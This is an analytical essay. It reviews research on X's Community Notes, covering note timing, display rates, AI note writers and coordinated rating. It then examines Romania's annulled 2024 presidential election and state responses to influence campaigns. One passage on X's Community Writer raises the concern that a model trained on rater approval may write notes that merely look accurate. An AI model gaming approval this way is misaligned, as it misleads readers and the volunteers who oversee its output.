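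Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) tracked 40,074 posts in early 2023 for *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*. They compared each post that displayed a note with a combination of several posts without notes that had spread in the same way until the note appeared. Posts with notes got 45.7% fewer reposts than their comparisons after the note appeared, but only 11.4% fewer over their whole lives. These figures imply that about three-quarters of the reposts a post would have received without a note came before the note appeared.

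| Time between post and note | Fall in reposts after the note | Fall over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | 49% | 25% |
| 12 to 23 hours | 43% | 12% |
| 23 to 47 hours | 38% | 4% |
| More than 47 hours | 2% | almost none |

Very late notes may do some harm. In the slowest group, views after the note grew about 12% more than expected, perhaps because the note drew attention to a post that people had stopped reading.

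### Most notes arrive late or never appear

Chuai and colleagues found that displayed notes appeared a median of 18.1 hours after the post, whereas posts had typically received half of their first 36 hours' reposts within about six hours. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 15.3 hours, which is still far too slow. This delay probably explains why another analysis by Chuai's team, cited by Borenstein, Warren and colleagues in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025), found no effect on engagement with misinformation. A note can sharply reduce the reposts that follow it while the programme barely changes the total.

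Notes take time to write and rate. For health claims, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median wait of 10.4 hours for a first note and another 7.2 hours for a verdict. Almost 88% of the health notes never got a verdict.

Andreou and Sirivianos found that, across all topics, X displayed 10.85% of the 2.3 million notes with enough ratings to score. This figure makes useful corrections seem rarer than they are, because some notes are poor and several people often write about the same post. Slaughter and colleagues found that 16.9% of posts with a proposed note eventually had one displayed. But *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared.

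A better test starts with posts that readers doubted. Wack and Warren collected 29,294 posts from early 2026 that people had asked Grok, X's AI assistant, to check. Only 3.3% carried a displayed note. Many needed no correction, since Grok rated slightly more than half of the posts true when it gave a clear verdict. But even if every displayed note had been on a post that Grok rated false, the notes would have covered only about a tenth of the posts it rated false.

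X does not display notes that confirm a post is accurate, so the system doesn't help readers who wrongly doubt a true post. Contributors still wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in Wack and Warren's sample. X says it plans to allow them eventually. They could be useful, because a review of 67 experimental papers found that people are worse at recognising true news than false news.

Missing notes can also mislead people. In an experiment by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues, warnings on some false headlines made those without warnings seem more accurate. Slaughter and colleagues could not test whether this happens on X. If it does, a reader who has learned to expect notes might take a missing note as a sign that the post is accurate, even though a note may have been written but not yet received its tenth rating.

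### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has allowed outside developers to run AI programs that propose notes, though human contributors still decide which notes appear. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the programme at X, explain how it limits these AI writers in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. The number of notes a writer may propose each day depends on its hit rate, which is its notes rated helpful minus those rated unhelpful, divided by all its recent notes that got enough attention. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

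X's own program, the Community Writer, wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed notes in June 2026, while using only 22% of contributors' ratings. When it and another writer both proposed notes on a post, its note came first 60% of the time. Human writers still matter, because 30% of the posts with a displayed note had no AI proposal. Another 42% had no human proposal, so many of those posts might have gone uncorrected without AI. In September 2026, 86% more notes were newly displayed each day than a year earlier.

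AI can shorten the wait for a note much more easily than the wait for ratings. According to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), the number of proposed notes rose by 59% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but ratings per note fell by 35%, which implies that total ratings rose by only about 3%. To save volunteers' time, the Community Writer deletes its own notes if they seem unlikely to pass, sometimes after only three ratings. This gives notes that rate poorly at first less chance to win support from the other side.

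The AI's training poses another problem. X trains one of the Community Writer's models on which notes people have found helpful, and other models filter out drafts that contributors would probably reject. The program checks sources, but its overall target is approval. A model trained to win approval may learn to write accurate notes, or notes that merely look accurate to a busy volunteer. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) warns that raters avoid notes that take effort to assess, so they are least likely to check the notes that most need it.

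Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation and built an AI note writer, reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme. X still doesn't choose which notes appear, but it now drafts about half of them. If its models share a blind spot, their notes will repeat it, and only the raters can stop this common-source error.

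### Agreement is not truth

Two camps can agree on something false, and the model has no information about the world to correct them. Political disagreement among contributors will probably cancel out partisan errors, but not errors that both camps share. For example, both camps might approve a note that repeated a widespread misconception about nutrition.

The evidence on accuracy is nevertheless encouraging. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Matthew Allen and others in which 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. Vaccines are a favourable case because contributors have a large body of research to cite, so the result may not hold for breaking news. Contributors also seem to care about evidence. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (Solovev and Pröllochs, 2025) found that raters preferred notes with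 links to outside sources, but liked them less when the source was highly biased towards either side.

Experts disagree with each other more than the objection implies. Wack and Warren cite a test in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts and agreed with each other only 59.3% of the time. A crowd that disagrees with one fact-checker is therefore not necessarily wrong.

### True corrections that divide people

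A more serious problem is that the rule hides accurate notes that one camp dislikes. Wojcik and colleagues accepted this when they designed the model because they considered displaying a bad note worse than missing a good one. The problem mainly affects political topics. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X displayed 27% of notes about scams, but only 7% of those about elections or immigration and 6% of those about Israel and Gaza.

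People may write worse notes about Gaza than about fake cryptocurrency giveaways, so the low rates don't prove that X is hiding good notes. But a rule based on agreement will struggle to correct a false claim that one party's supporters badly want to believe. Shortly before the 2026 midterms, eNCA's *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reported on research that found that the vast majority of false claims about the elections had no flag, including some that X's owner, Elon Musk, had promoted.

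Andreou and Sirivianos also found that people disagree along two axes, but each of X's models uses only one. The first axis appears to be left versus right. They interpret the second as trust in institutions, because notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine have the most extreme scores on it. Among notes with at least 100 ratings and little left-right disagreement, X displayed 71.5% of those with little disagreement on the second axis, but only 11.7% of those with the most.

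A note that quotes a health agency could therefore get support from both Democrats and Republicans and still fail because people who distrust health agencies reject it. Adding the second axis to the model would not automatically get such notes shown, since their note terms are low either way. X would have to decide whether a correction needs support from people who distrust its source. If X requires that support, many accurate notes about vaccines will stay hidden. Otherwise, the notes will appear but may not persuade the people who most need them.

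Some corrections are missing because too few people volunteer. Only 1,921 of the 2.3 million scored notes were in Greek script, and they received a median of 19 ratings, about half the global median. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of participation across languages, points out that no algorithm can correct a post if nobody writes a note on it.

### Coordinated raters

Groups can also try to manipulate the ratings. CJR's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a note that refuted a conspiracy theorist's claim about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note appeared about three hours after someone proposed it. The conspiracy theorist asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate it unhelpful, and about a day later it was gone. Ratings from other users might have caused this, but researchers found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another.

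Hiding a note is easier than getting a bad one displayed. In the worked example, note B would disappear if its approval in just one camp fell from 80% to below 60%, whereas a false note needs approval from both camps to appear. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) shows that this is possible in the core model, where coordinated accounts can fake agreement between groups.

The paper analyses only that core, to which X and Meta have added protections against coordinated rating. The 2022 version already ignored contributors whose early ratings matched the eventual outcome less than two-thirds of the time. This rule keeps out careless and hostile raters, but it may also exclude honest people who are often in the minority. X publishes its code and ratings data, so outsiders can at least look for manipulation.

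### Professional fact-checkers and public trust

Users who write notes often rely on the work of professional fact-checkers. Borenstein and colleagues found that notes about misleading stories that others had already documented were twice as likely to cite fact-checkers as other sources. Checking a claim can mean telephoning a hospital or finding the original video, which volunteers with only a few minutes to spare usually won't do. Platforms that use notes as a reason to stop paying fact-checkers may therefore be losing one of the notes' best sources.

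Supporters reply that the public trusts notes more. Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, showed 1,810 Americans 36 posts, with either a note or a simple warning label on the misleading ones. People across the political spectrum trusted the notes more than the labels, whether the labels came from experts or from other users. Drolsbach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the notes' explanations of what was wrong, which the labels lacked. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) points out that the experiment did not include explanations written by professionals. The experiment is therefore good evidence that corrections should include explanations, but it only weakly supports replacing the experts.

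A platform could pay professionals to investigate and let users decide which explanations to display. Meta instead chose to replace its American fact-checkers. Meta's *Community Notes* says users can now add context on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. TikTok and YouTube have adopted similar systems, according to Miller and colleagues.

X is trying to reduce the damage from late notes. According to a submission published by the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, X began testing a new scoring method in November 2025 after criticism that notes were too slow. In July 2026, Musk said X would send people direct messages about posts that later receive a note (Campbell, 2026, *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*). The messages could reach some of the people who saw a false claim in its first six hours, if they open them, but would not affect the nine in ten notes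 that never appear.

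## Romania's annulled election and the limits of state protection

On 6 December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election because it concluded that an illegal online campaign had distorted voters' choices. This remedy was far stronger than the one on X, where users decide which corrections appear and the post itself stays up.

The first round had taken place on 24 November. Călin Georgescu, an independent who opposes Western support for Ukraine, came first with 22.94% of the vote. Elena Lasconi, a centre-right mayor, took the other place in the run-off, 2,740 votes ahead of the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu. The court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. When it annulled the election four days later, Romanians abroad had already begun voting in the run-off.

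### What the intelligence notes contained

On 4 December President Klaus Iohannis declassified notes from several security services. The Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) describes a network of 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote. Organisers used the messaging app Telegram to tell supporters which hashtags and emojis to post, and how to alter copied videos so that TikTok would treat them as original. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate* (2024) also describes Telegram as the campaign's unofficial command hub.

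Georgescu declared no campaign spending, but TikTok confirmed to Romanian officials that a user called "bogpr" had paid $381,000 in a month to accounts involved in promoting Georgescu. The service identified the user as Bogdan Peșchir. Election officials ordered the removal of posts that lacked the label Romanian law requires. TikTok replied that it had blocked them in Romania, but later checks found campaign material still visible on election day.

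The missing labels may have given Georgescu an advantage. According to the Intelligence Service, TikTok categorised the network's posts as entertainment and showed them widely, while it heavily filtered his rivals' posts. If so, his rivals reached fewer people because they labelled their posts as the law required.

Other evidence in the note is much weaker. The service interpreted the accounts' lack of shared internet addresses as a deliberate method, but thousands of unconnected volunteers would not share addresses either. TikTok told officials that 1,183 accounts had used the hashtag #CG11 in all their videos. Only 76 of these (6%) existed purely to promote Georgescu, and TikTok associated most of the others with real people who had posted voluntarily.

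Brussels Signal's opinion piece *Zero evidence* (2025) argues that the notes provide no real basis for claims of a Russian attack. It mocks the service for listing 797 accounts that were older than the TikTok brand name. This objection is weak, because TikTok absorbed an older app, Musical.ly, along with its users' accounts.

The government's own evidence raises a more serious difficulty. The Romanian Ministry of Internal Affairs' *Information Note*, declassified the same day, reports that analysts found no artificial amplification on TikTok up to 24 November. The surge to hundreds of millions of views came after 25 November, when people had already voted and Georgescu was the biggest story in the country.

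### A campaign that another party paid for

The ministry also described about 130 influencer accounts that had posted videos about the qualities of a good president, using a hashtag that means "balance and uprightness". The videos did not name a candidate, but many comments under them named Georgescu, some apparently from fake accounts. Most of the influencers, who earned about 400 lei (€80) per 20,000 followers, did not know whom they were promoting. The ministry called the campaign "identical" to one Russia had run in Ukraine before the invasion.

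Less than three weeks after the annulment, the investigative outlet Snoop.ro reported that the National Liberal Party, a member of the governing coalition, had paid for this campaign. Kroet (2024), in *Romanian centre-right party's TikTok campaign used for far-right win*, reports that a communications agency, Kensington, picked the influencers for the party. According to IntelliNews' *Romanian liberals orchestrated Georgescu campaign funding, investigation reveals*, the information came from Romania's tax agency, and the videos received 2.4 million views.

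Kensington denies promoting Georgescu. In Spotmedia.ro's *The company that carried out PNL's TikTok campaigns denies promoting Călin Georgescu*, it says that it chose a different hashtag, which changed on the influencer platform without its involvement. Somebody may therefore have hijacked the campaign that the party had bought, and the hijacker could still have been Russian. But the reporting badly weakens the ministry's comparison, because the most specific sign of a Russian method in the ministry's note was a campaign that a mainstream Romanian party had apparently commissioned.

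### What investigators have established

| Claim | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| One user paid $381,000 to accounts involved in promoting Georgescu | TikTok confirmed it to Romanian officials |
| Georgescu declared no spending | On the public record; what he knew about other people's payments is a separate question |
| Unlabelled campaign posts stayed online | Romanian officials found them after TikTok said it had blocked them |
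| The National Liberals paid for the influencer campaign | Journalists reported it from tax-agency findings; the agency that ran it denies promoting Georgescu |
| Russia directed or financed the campaign | Alleged by officials and prosecutors, but not proved in court |
| The campaign changed who reached the run-off | Not shown |

The declassified notes strongly suggested Russian involvement without stating it, according to the Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia’s Digital Trace in Romania’s Political Crisis*. The foreign intelligence service called Romania a target of Russian hybrid actions, which is very likely true but does not connect Russia to any particular video. VSquare reported that by May 2025 prosecutors had formally accused Georgescu's main backer of buying votes, but nobody had been able to prove Russian influence.

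That September the prosecutor general described a broad Russian campaign against Romania and announced charges against Georgescu. The charges mainly concern an alleged plan for violence in Bucharest after the annulment, so a conviction would not show who was behind the TikTok campaign. Judges allowed the trial of Georgescu, the mercenary leader Horațiu Potra and 20 others to begin in August 2026 (Dumitrescu (2026), in *Romania’s High Court clears trial of far-right ex-candidate Georgescu*). It was still under way in late October (Stoian (2026), in *Un nou termen la Curtea de Apel Bucureşti pentru Călin Georgescu*).

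Georgescu is also a suspect in a €1.1 million fraud case unrelated to the election. He denies wrongdoing, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Romanian court detains pro-Russian former presidential candidate Georgescu for 30 days* (2026).

The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok in December 2024 over its handling of risks to the election from its recommendation system and political advertising. Opening a case means that the Commission had grounds for suspicion, but it does not establish that TikTok broke the law.

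### The court's reasoning

Dobrescu (2025) summarises the ruling in *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President*. The court found that one candidate's supporters had promoted him aggressively without the required labels, and that he had received preferential treatment on social media. It held that this violated voters' right to be correctly informed and the other candidates' right to an equal chance. The court also contrasted Georgescu's declared budget of zero with the intelligence notes, and noted that campaigns cost money. It concluded only that this raised "suspicions" of illegal financing, although the ruling cancelled more than nine million votes.

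The court made this ruling on its own initiative, under a constitutional article that requires it to ensure that presidential elections follow the proper procedure. It ruled only two days after the notes were released, so hardly anyone had time to test the evidence.

Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024) calls the decision extreme and unprecedented in European constitutional history. Courts had annulled presidential run-offs before, in Ukraine in 2004 because of fraud and in Austria in 2016 because counting rules were broken. The Romanian decision was new because the court objected to how voters had formed their opinions.

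### When may a court annul an election?

The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, set out conditions for cancelling election results in its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025), but expressly declined to judge the Romanian decision. *Venice Commission*, by the Romanian human rights group APADOR-CH, goes further than the report and concludes that the annulment violated several democratic standards, though the group had reasons for this reading.

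To annul an election, a court needs clearly established facts that prove significant irregularities. It also needs "genuine and objective doubts" about whether the result was true. It doesn't need proof that the irregularities changed the result, because the commission considers that too high a hurdle. A court that acts on its own initiative has to show what evidence it relied on and why that evidence convinced it. The people affected must have some chance to respond.

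The commission finds it hard to see how the content of a candidate's online messages could justify an annulment, since rivals routinely call each other's claims disinformation. Rules on campaign money and transparency do apply online. But doing very well on social media does not break any rule, and a judge has to decide whether support from other people was really part of the campaign. A decision to annul must not rest solely on classified intelligence, because outsiders could not verify it.

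The Romanian ruling meets some of these conditions. It concerned labels and money as well as misinformation, and the notes were public by the time of the decision. But the notes left out most of the data behind the services' conclusions, so publishing them met the wording of the last condition more than its purpose.

### Did anyone show that votes changed?

Nobody has shown that the TikTok campaign caused Georgescu's victory. The Intelligence Service wrote that the campaign "managed to ensure" it, but its evidence was mainly the timing. Polls put him below 1% in early November, at 6.2% in the middle of the month and at 10.6% three or four days before the vote. Either a covert campaign or sincere enthusiasm spread through ordinary sharing would explain this rise, and the gap between 10.6% and the result could reflect voters whom the pollsters missed.

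The Austrian judges could compare the number of postal votes affected by irregularities, about 78,000, with the winning margin of about 31,000. In Romania, no one can say which voters saw the illegal posts, let alone which of them would otherwise have voted differently.

Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of Ciolacu, who came third, so the illegal promotion put him in the top two only if it won him roughly one in six of his votes. A much smaller effect could have changed who came second. Suppose the influencer campaign's 2.4 million views each reached a different voter, and one in 100 of those voters switched to Georgescu as a result. He would have gained 24,000 votes, far too few to explain his own success. But if 14,000 of those voters would otherwise have chosen Ciolacu and 10,000 Lasconi, Ciolacu would have reached the run-off in her place.

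In a race this close, almost any irregularity "may have affected the outcome", so that condition does little to protect voters. Most of the protection has to come from requiring strict proof of a serious breach of the law. Romania's own threshold appears stricter than the commission's minimum. The commission lists Romania among the countries where a judge must find it more likely than not that the irregularities affected the result.

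The right standard of proof also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If wrongly annulling an election does three times as much harm as wrongly letting one stand, a court should annul only when it is at least 75% sure that the result was distorted. Annulling a valid election is probably the worse mistake in most cases, because it teaches voters that officials can overrule them. The court's defenders could argue that it was right to act before the run-off, because Georgescu might have been president within weeks and would then have been far harder to remove. That is a good argument, but postponing the run-off while experts examined the evidence would also have kept him out of office.

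### The rerun and its effect on trust

In March 2025 the electoral bureau rejected Georgescu's application to stand again, and the Constitutional Court upheld the decision. According to the Venice Commission, most of its member states do not exclude a candidate whose violations led to an annulment, though they may exclude one who has a criminal conviction. Georgescu had no such conviction, so the authorities relied on conclusions that no trial had tested.

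George Simion, a nationalist who supported Georgescu, won the first round of the rerun on 4 May with 41% of the vote. Nicușor Dan, the pro-European mayor of Bucharest, beat him in the run-off two weeks later by 53.6% to 46.4%.

Turnout, one measure of whether people had given up on elections, did not fall after the annulment. It was 52.6% in November 2024, 53.2% in the first round of the rerun and 64.7% in the run-off. The nationalist vote did not rise much either. Georgescu and Simion together won 36.8% in November, and Simion alone won about four points more in the first round in May.

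These figures are only indirect evidence about trust, because people may vote in large numbers because they are furious with the courts. Even a survey that found a fall in trust would be hard to interpret. Within a few months, Romanians learned of the covert campaign, had their election annulled and saw the leading candidate excluded, and a simple comparison of trust before and after could not separate the effects of these events.

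The annulment did not end covert campaigning. *The inauthentic network industry* (2025), a report by the Romanian think tank EFOR, identified 600 videos from inauthentic TikTok networks with over 100 million views in the 30 days before its publication that April. Of these, 270 promoted Simion and 180 promoted Crin Antonescu, the governing coalition's candidate. EFOR thought that politicians had taken Georgescu's campaign as a model. Yet the rerun's result stood, which makes it harder to believe that the same rule applied to everyone.

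### How an issue becomes a security threat

Securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed in the 1990s, describes how governments come to treat a political problem as a matter of survival. Someone with authority declares that the existence of something valuable, such as a state, is in danger. If the relevant audience accepts this, the government can use measures that people would normally reject. The theory is about how the threat is presented and received, so it applies equally to real and imaginary threats.

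The theory fits Romania quite well. The security services and the president presented a TikTok campaign as a danger to national sovereignty, and the judges accepted this. The ballots were the same on 6 December as on 2 December, but the court now had a set of intelligence notes that described the election as the target of an attack. Much of the wider public never accepted this description, which may be why the dispute has lasted so long. Whether the judges were right depends on the evidence about payments and labels, which the theory does not assess.

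Bartoszewicz (2024), in *Epistemic Security and the Monopoly on Knowledge*, describes how governments since the Cold War have extended "security" to ever more areas of life and come to see those areas in terms of risk. The second change may matter more in the long run. People expect an emergency to end, but there is always some risk that voters will believe something false, so a government that sets out to manage this risk never has to stop.

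### The case against state protection

The Swedish political scientist Hedvig Ördén objects to the idea that the state can secure citizens' judgement for them. She draws on Hannah Arendt, who held that people form political judgements together, by considering how matters look to others who disagree. Keeping intruders out makes a bank's computers work better, but political judgement depends on encountering other people's opinions, so it gets worse if officials keep them out. A policy that treats voters as vulnerable minds may therefore damage the capacity it is meant to protect, even if every claim it removes is false.

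The danger in Bartoszewicz's title, a monopoly on knowledge, is a separate one. Citizens tolerate the state's monopoly on force partly because they can vote out a government that abuses it. They need independent information to know whether it has. If the government also certifies which information is reliable, it controls the evidence by which voters judge it, and they may never discover the abuse. Romania shows a mild version of this problem. Services answerable to the state supplied the evidence for cancelling an election that the governing parties had just lost. No conspiracy is needed for such an arrangement to go wrong, since officials can sincerely mistake a threat to their side for a threat to the country. (Russia and China, which treat unwelcome foreign news as a breach of information security, have gone much further.)

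Buzzell is a more sympathetic critic. He largely dismisses the objection that defending people against hostile information is paternalistic, but he thinks states are reacting to emergencies without working out what they want to protect. Hostile campaigns often encourage distrust and division, which are difficult to distinguish from legitimate scepticism and ordinary disagreement. Drawing an analogy with ecology, he recommends that states start with what a healthy information environment would look like and treat the causes of damage instead of filtering out bad content. This could mean more interference, such as changing who owns platforms or how they rank posts. His approach would avoid many disputes about individual posts, but people would still disagree about what counts as healthy.

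The best reply to all three is that doing nothing is also a choice for the state. TikTok's software already determined which candidates people saw, and undisclosed money already affected what influencers said. If the authorities had ignored this, they would have given the advantage to whoever was most willing to break the law. The 2025 networks suggest that rivals quickly learn this. Ördén's exchange of opinions also works badly if many of the apparent participants are fake or paid by a hidden sponsor.

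I think the reply and the criticisms are compatible, because they concern different powers. The reply is a strong argument for enforcing rules on payments, labels and fake accounts, but a much weaker one for letting officials cancel votes or decide what voters should believe.

### Sweden, the United States and the European Union

Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which opened in January 2022, identifies and analyses foreign influence campaigns, trains officials and journalists, and warns the public. It cannot remove posts or annul votes, and ministers may not tell it how to decide individual cases. When a campaign falsely claimed that social services were kidnapping Muslim children, Swedish authorities responded mainly by publicly explaining how child protection works.

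The agency handles only foreign influence. This limit keeps it out of most domestic arguments, but it is hard to apply. The kidnapping story spread abroad but drew on the grievances of parents in Sweden. The Romanian influencer campaign shows that analysts could also mistake a domestic operation for a foreign one because the two can look alike.

*Designing for Resilience*, Berk's paper for the democracy institute International IDEA, examines Sweden alongside France, Moldova and Spain. Berk recommends a transparent public institution at arm's length from the executive, with civil society involved in its work. He also warns that good practice rarely transfers easily between countries. Swedes trust their public agencies more than most Europeans do, so Romanians might be much more suspicious of a similar body.

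The United States has moved in the other direction. In February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. In April the State Department closed the successor to its Global Engagement Center, which had tracked foreign propaganda, and in August the director of national intelligence announced plans to dismantle the Foreign Malign Influence Center.

Supporters of the closures argue that the government had been censoring Americans indirectly. In their view, because the First Amendment forbids officials to suppress lawful speech, officials should not be able to pressure platforms or pay others to do it. The Global Engagement Center had given money to the Global Disinformation Index, which separately published a list of American news sites it considered risky for advertisers. The sites were mostly conservative, and some of them sued. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024),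 a related case about pressure on platforms, the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs had not shown that officials caused their alleged harm, so it did not decide whether the pressure was legal.

These are good reasons to ban secret requests to platforms and to stop funding groups that rate domestic news, but not to stop looking for covert foreign accounts, since telling the public who runs an account does not silence anyone. Vice President JD Vance made a different argument in Munich in February 2025, saying that if a few hundred thousand dollars of foreign digital advertising could destroy a democracy, it was not very strong to begin with. He had a point about the annulment, but a weak democracy needs campaign finance rules more than a strong one does.

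The European Democracy Shield, which the European Commission presented in November 2025, has more force than Sweden's agency but less than Romania's annulment. It includes a network of fact-checkers, a protocol for responding to large information incidents, and a European Centre for Democratic Resilience, where member states can share warnings and expertise. It does not let the EU annul an election, but it works alongside the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

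| Model | Strongest power | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Romania's Constitutional Court | Cancelling an election | Overruling voters on weak evidence |
| Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency | Public warnings | Mistaking domestic campaigns for foreign ones |
| United States since 2025 | Prosecution under existing laws | Nobody notices a covert campaign in time |
| European Democracy Shield, with the Digital Services Act | Large fines on platforms | Platforms remove lawful speech to be safe |

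Even transparency rules can have perverse effects. Since October 2025, an EU regulation has required detailed labels on political advertisements. Google and Meta responded by no longer selling political advertising in the EU. Candidates could therefore no longer buy labelled advertisements from them, but nothing in the companies' withdrawal stopped anyone from secretly paying influencers.

### Safeguards on state action

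The first safeguard is to act on covert conduct, whatever viewpoint it promotes. Investigators can establish that payments were secret, accounts were fake or labels were missing without deciding whether a candidate is right about NATO. In Romania, this rule would have applied to the networks promoting Antonescu as well as those promoting Simion. It would not have applied to volunteers who posted #CG11 because they liked Georgescu, even if they had read instructions on Telegram first.

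Officials should also publish their evidence, including any that conflicts with their account. In this case, they should have published the Interior Ministry's finding about amplification alongside the Intelligence Service's claim that TikTok had secured the victory, with enough data for researchers to check both. Journalists needed less than three weeks to trace the influencer campaign to the National Liberals. If the court had waited that long, it would at least have known that one of the notes was unreliable on an important point.

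A body should not review its own decisions. The Venice Commission recommends that the highest electoral body decide whether to annul an election and that a court then review the decision. In Romania, the Constitutional Court started the case, assessed the evidence and gave the final ruling. The European Court of Human Rights later rejected Georgescu's complaint without examining whether the annulment was justified, because the European Convention's right to free elections covers elections to legislatures, not to a presidency like Romania's.

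Time limits matter because emergency measures tend to benefit whoever is in office. *The Annulment of the 2024 Romanian Presidential Election* (2025) points out that the ruling extended the incumbent's term. Iohannis stayed on until he resigned in February 2025, and voters waited five months for a new first round. A law could require a new election within, say, 90 days, and let any candidate's exclusion lapse unless a criminal court confirms it.

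These safeguards take time, which a manipulator can exploit in the last days of a campaign. Authorities therefore need milder powers that they can use earlier. Romanian officials sent TikTok their order on the morning of 21 November, three days before the vote, and waited about 30 hours for a reply, which was wrong. An electoral authority that could require labels within hours, fine a platform for ignoring the order and defend its decision before a judge within days might have corrected much of the unfairness before anyone voted.
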